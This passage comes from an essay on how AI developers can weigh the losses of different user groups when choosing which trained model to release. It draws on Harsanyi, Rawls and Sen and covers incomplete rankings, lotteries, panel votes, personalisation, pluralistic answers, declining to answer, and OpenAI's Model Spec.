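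Harsanyi did accept maximin as an approximation for practical problems such as setting tax rates, partly because it needs less detailed comparisons between people. The same advantage applies to AI. Perhaps nobody knows whether cutting a loss from 0.60 to 0.50 helps someone as much as cutting it from 0.20 to 0.10. If high losses matter disproportionately and the developer squares every loss to reflect this, the choice under equal weights moves from A to B. The worst-group choice is still C, because squaring doesn't change which of two losses is larger.

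Harsanyi would use such a result as a limit. If a study based on maximin recommends a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian can conclude that the right rate is no higher, and probably a little lower. A developer could likewise treat C as the furthest it should go in South's favour.

### The case for leaving models unranked

The case for the intersection ranking also starts from uncertainty about the weights. If every weight for South between 0.4 and 0.6 is defensible, nobody knows enough to say that either A or B is better than the other. Both are better than D under all of these weights, and the developer can act on that. The choice between A and B should be made by a procedure that the affected people have reason to accept.

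Sen defends this kind of incompleteness in *Reason and Justice* with the example of Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think as hard as he can and still find neither outcome better, nor the two equally bad. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. Ashraf reached this incomplete ranking by reasoning, so more thought need not complete it.

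Partial agreement has also been enough for major reforms, even without a shared picture of the ideal society. Sen points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery, though they would probably have disagreed about how large a role markets should have afterwards.

Sen uses this to criticize Rawls, whose theory needs everyone behind the veil of ignorance to agree on one set of principles. The veil can remove self-interest, but impartial people may still disagree about, for example, how much economic equality matters relative to personal liberty. Rawls wanted a theory of justice to rank as many conflicting claims as possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theory has no formula for many conflicts between basic liberties, such as free speech and personal security in cases of hate speech. Those conflicts have to be settled by democratic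 or judicial procedures, which can make mistakes. A developer who leaves A and B unranked and lets such a procedure choose is doing what Rawls's own theory also requires in some cases.

### Three objections to an incomplete ranking

Even if the developer leaves A and B unranked, it still has to train something, and gradient descent requires a definite number to minimize. Sen answers the general form of this objection with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to eat from one of them. Likewise, the developer has good reason to release A or B without ranking them, because either is better than releasing nothing.

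Training is manageable too. The developer can train one model with South's weight at 0.4 and another with it at 0.6, which gives A and B, the two models left after the ranking. But training only at the ends of the range can miss candidates. If the range were 0.5 to 0.65, it would give A and C, although B is the best model for weights between 0.545 and 0.615. The developer would therefore need some runs in between, and more of them as the number of groups grows.

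More worryingly, incompleteness can keep whichever model came first in place. Suppose the developer already runs A, because ordinary training produced it, and will replace it only with a model that ranks higher. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.6, nothing ranks above A, so A stays indefinitely, as B would if the developer had started with B. This policy would preserve any advantage a group already had, like a gradient method that takes only steps that help every group.

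The bias towards the current model comes from the rule for replacing it, though, not from the ranking itself. A developer can treat the current model as one of the candidates and set a deadline for choosing. If the deadline passes without a decision, a lottery between A and B would be fairer than keeping A by default. Switching can harm people who rely on the current model, but the developer should count that harm in the losses of the other candidates, where people can examine it.

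The objection from wide disagreement is the hardest to answer. If North's representatives want South to have a weight of 0.1 and South's want 0.9, all six pairs of models are unranked. Sen thinks an ethical claim must meet some standard of impartiality before it counts as a reason. He quotes a character in Shakespeare's *King John* who says he will condemn the rich while he is a beggar and beggars once he is rich. A developer could apply this standard by asking representatives to propose weights as if they didn't know which group they would belong to. If their proposed weights for South then fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the weightings would agree on how to rank four of the six pairs. The people behind the veil wouldn't all have to agree, because the veil would be used to narrow the set of admissible weights instead of to choose a rule.

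Another option is to rank one model above another when at least 90% of a panel agrees. But the 10% who disagree can be different people each time. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, as few as 80% may prefer A to C, so the developer would rank A above B and B above C but leave A and C unranked. The developer would also have to explain to the outvoted 10% why their weights don't count.

How often disagreement leaves options unranked depends on the kind of decision. The data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* suggest that when allocating kidneys and donated food, people differ mostly in how strongly they hold their preferences. In trolley problems and in choosing between chatbot responses, they also disagree about which option is better. An option that everyone favours ranks higher under every weighting, so an incomplete ranking should settle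 many more decisions about kidneys than about chatbot responses.

### Discarding some models, then choosing

The developer can combine the two approaches by first discarding every model that ranks below another under all admissible weightings, then using some other method to choose from the rest. Discarding these models loses nothing, because a robust objective over the same weightings would never have chosen a model that is worse than another under all of them. Separating the steps also shows people which part of the decision rests on agreement.

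If South's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, the choice is between A and B, and the result depends on the method of choosing. Minimising the worst-case loss gives B, while minimising the worst-case regret gives A. If all users vote for the model that serves them better, the larger group wins. Alternatively, a neutral panel could vote based on the weights its members consider fair. Three members who would give South 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 prefer A by two to one, but adding two members who favour 0.55 and 0.6 gives B a majority. For repeated decisions, the panel vote seems better because the larger group would win every vote among users.

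A lottery gives each side a chance, but the losing side may get a model it finds very bad. *Algorithmic Impact* suggests improving on this by using the lottery only as a fallback. It sets each person's welfare floor at the welfare they would expect if a randomly drawn person decided.

In the four-model example, a lottery that draws someone from North or South with equal probability gives A half the time and C half the time. Its expected losses are 0.24 for North and 0.50 for South. B's losses are 0.22 and 0.50, so B is better than the lottery for North and just as good for South. A fails the test because it is worse than the lottery for South, and C and D fail because they are worse for North.

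The result depends on the odds. If the draw picks South 60% of the time, the expected losses are 0.268 and 0.48, and B is no longer good enough for South. A random mix of 80% B and 20% C, with losses of 0.252 and 0.48, is still good enough. Checking these floors doesn't require comparing North's losses with South's, because each group compares only its own results, but choosing the odds means deciding how much each group counts.

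Sen points out that people's preferences can also depend on how a choice is made and who makes it. People in South might accept A after a fair draw or a public debate, yet object to it if a company chose it privately. An argument based only on the losses leaves this out.

Deliberation could narrow the disagreement before anyone votes. Sen wants people to compare their partial rankings and revise them in light of others' reasons, and he would give special status to any comparison that everyone then accepts. Halpern and colleagues describe research on using AI in deliberation, including systems that mediate between participants and draft statements of common ground. Such a mediator is trained on some people's preferences, so a developer who uses one to choose the weights should check whether it favours the groups that supplied most of its training data.

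### Choices that can vary by user

The first premise of the case for hedging was that everyone must use the same model. If users can have different models, North can get A and South can get C, and nobody has to choose a weight.

Training a separate language model for each user is impractical because most people supply too little data. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that instead treat each person's tastes as a mix of a few shared components. The methods need only a handful of comparisons to estimate the mix, and then use a small set of extra parameters to adapt the shared model to that user.

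Giving users what they want works if they bear the consequences of the choice. If others bear them, it can shift the loss to someone who has no say.

| Choice | Who bears the loss | Can it vary by user? |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tone or language of an answer | The user | Yes |
| Summary of a political dispute | The user, and others affected by the user's vote | Within limits |
| Claim about a named private person | That person | No |
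| Instructions for making a weapon | Possible victims | No |
| Which patient receives a kidney | The patients | No |

People can reasonably want political summaries that start from their own values. But Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalisation narrows what people read and reinforces what they already believe, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. A developer might let users choose the level of detail and the examples while keeping the facts and the main opposing arguments the same for everyone.

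Personalisation doesn't remove the need for weights altogether, because the developer sometimes still has to choose one model for many people. The model has to answer new users before it knows anything about them, so the developer must choose a default, and many people will never change it. The adapted models also share most of their parameters, and training can still change the shared ones in ways that help North and hurt South.

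### Showing several views, or declining to answer

A model can sometimes avoid picking a side on a disputed moral question. Halpern and colleagues, drawing partly on a roadmap by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, list several ways to do this. It can set out a range of answers, write a statement that people with different views could accept, match the user's stated outlook, or give different answers at random in proportion to how many people hold them.

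Suppose 70% of people hold one view on assisted dying, 25% a second and 5% a third. A model could describe all three views to every user, or it could sample one view for each answer in proportion to its support. With sampling, one user in twenty would get the rarest view and may never learn of the others. Describing all three seems better for a question like this. Sampling suits requests such as story ideas, where variety across many answers matters and no single user needs to see the full range.

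Someone still has to decide which views belong in the range. Including a view held by one person in a thousand gives it far more attention than its share of the population, while requiring at least 10% support would exclude the third view on assisted dying. Training can also undo the intended balance. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which strong optimisation narrows a model's answers to a few high-reward ones and amplifies majority views. A developer who promises several views therefore has to check what the trained model writes.

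Declining to answer causes losses, as any other option does. If declining gave both groups a loss of 0.45, C would be better for both, and all four models would rank above declining over the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If every available answer had a loss of 0.70 for one of the groups, declining might be the best choice. People who can ask a doctor or a lawyer lose less from a refusal than people who can't. A system that allocates kidneys can't decline for long, because leaving a kidney unused is the worst outcome for every patient who could have received it.

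### How developers settle conflicts now

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, shows how one large developer handles disagreement. The first version, from 2024, had objectives, rules and default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the defaults, which included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on a later update, reaffirmed OpenAI's commitment to letting people customise its models and discuss ideas freely, with guardrails against real harm. This resembles the division between choices that can vary by user and choices that apply to everyone.

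The OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the Model Spec's chain of command, which determines whose instruction the model should follow when instructions conflict. The chain of command can't determine how much a loss for North counts against a gain for South, because the conflict between the two groups arises in training. People in the two groups are usually in separate conversations and never give the model conflicting instructions.

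Written principles don't supply the missing weights either. In a method called Constitutional AI, a developer trains a model to follow a list of principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that such a list is itself made by combining people's views, and that somebody must still use discretion when two principles conflict. For example, the list could include both fairness to all users and usefulness to most of them without determining whether to release A or C.

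Each group's weight comes from the make-up of the labeller pool. Many developers also replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns reward learning into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A response that wins many comparisons by 51 to 49 then ranks above one that wins slightly fewer by 90 to 10. A developer can adopt this rule without intending to decide how much minorities should count.

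Public consultation could make these choices more legitimate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls the Spec a public reference point that people can critique and help improve, and says it is investing in feedback mechanisms such as "collective alignment". But people need to see a trade-off before they can object to it, so a developer would also have to publish each group's losses under the models it considered, the range of weights it thought defensible, and how it chose among the remaining models.

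Rawls would have required this much openness, because he held that citizens should know the principles that govern their institutions. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had earlier suggested that utilitarianism might achieve its aims better if only an enlightened few knew of it. Secrecy would make it harder for groups to work out which false reports would benefit them. It would also leave the choice of weights to the developer alone. *Algorithmic Impact* warns that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but it leaves open who that should be.
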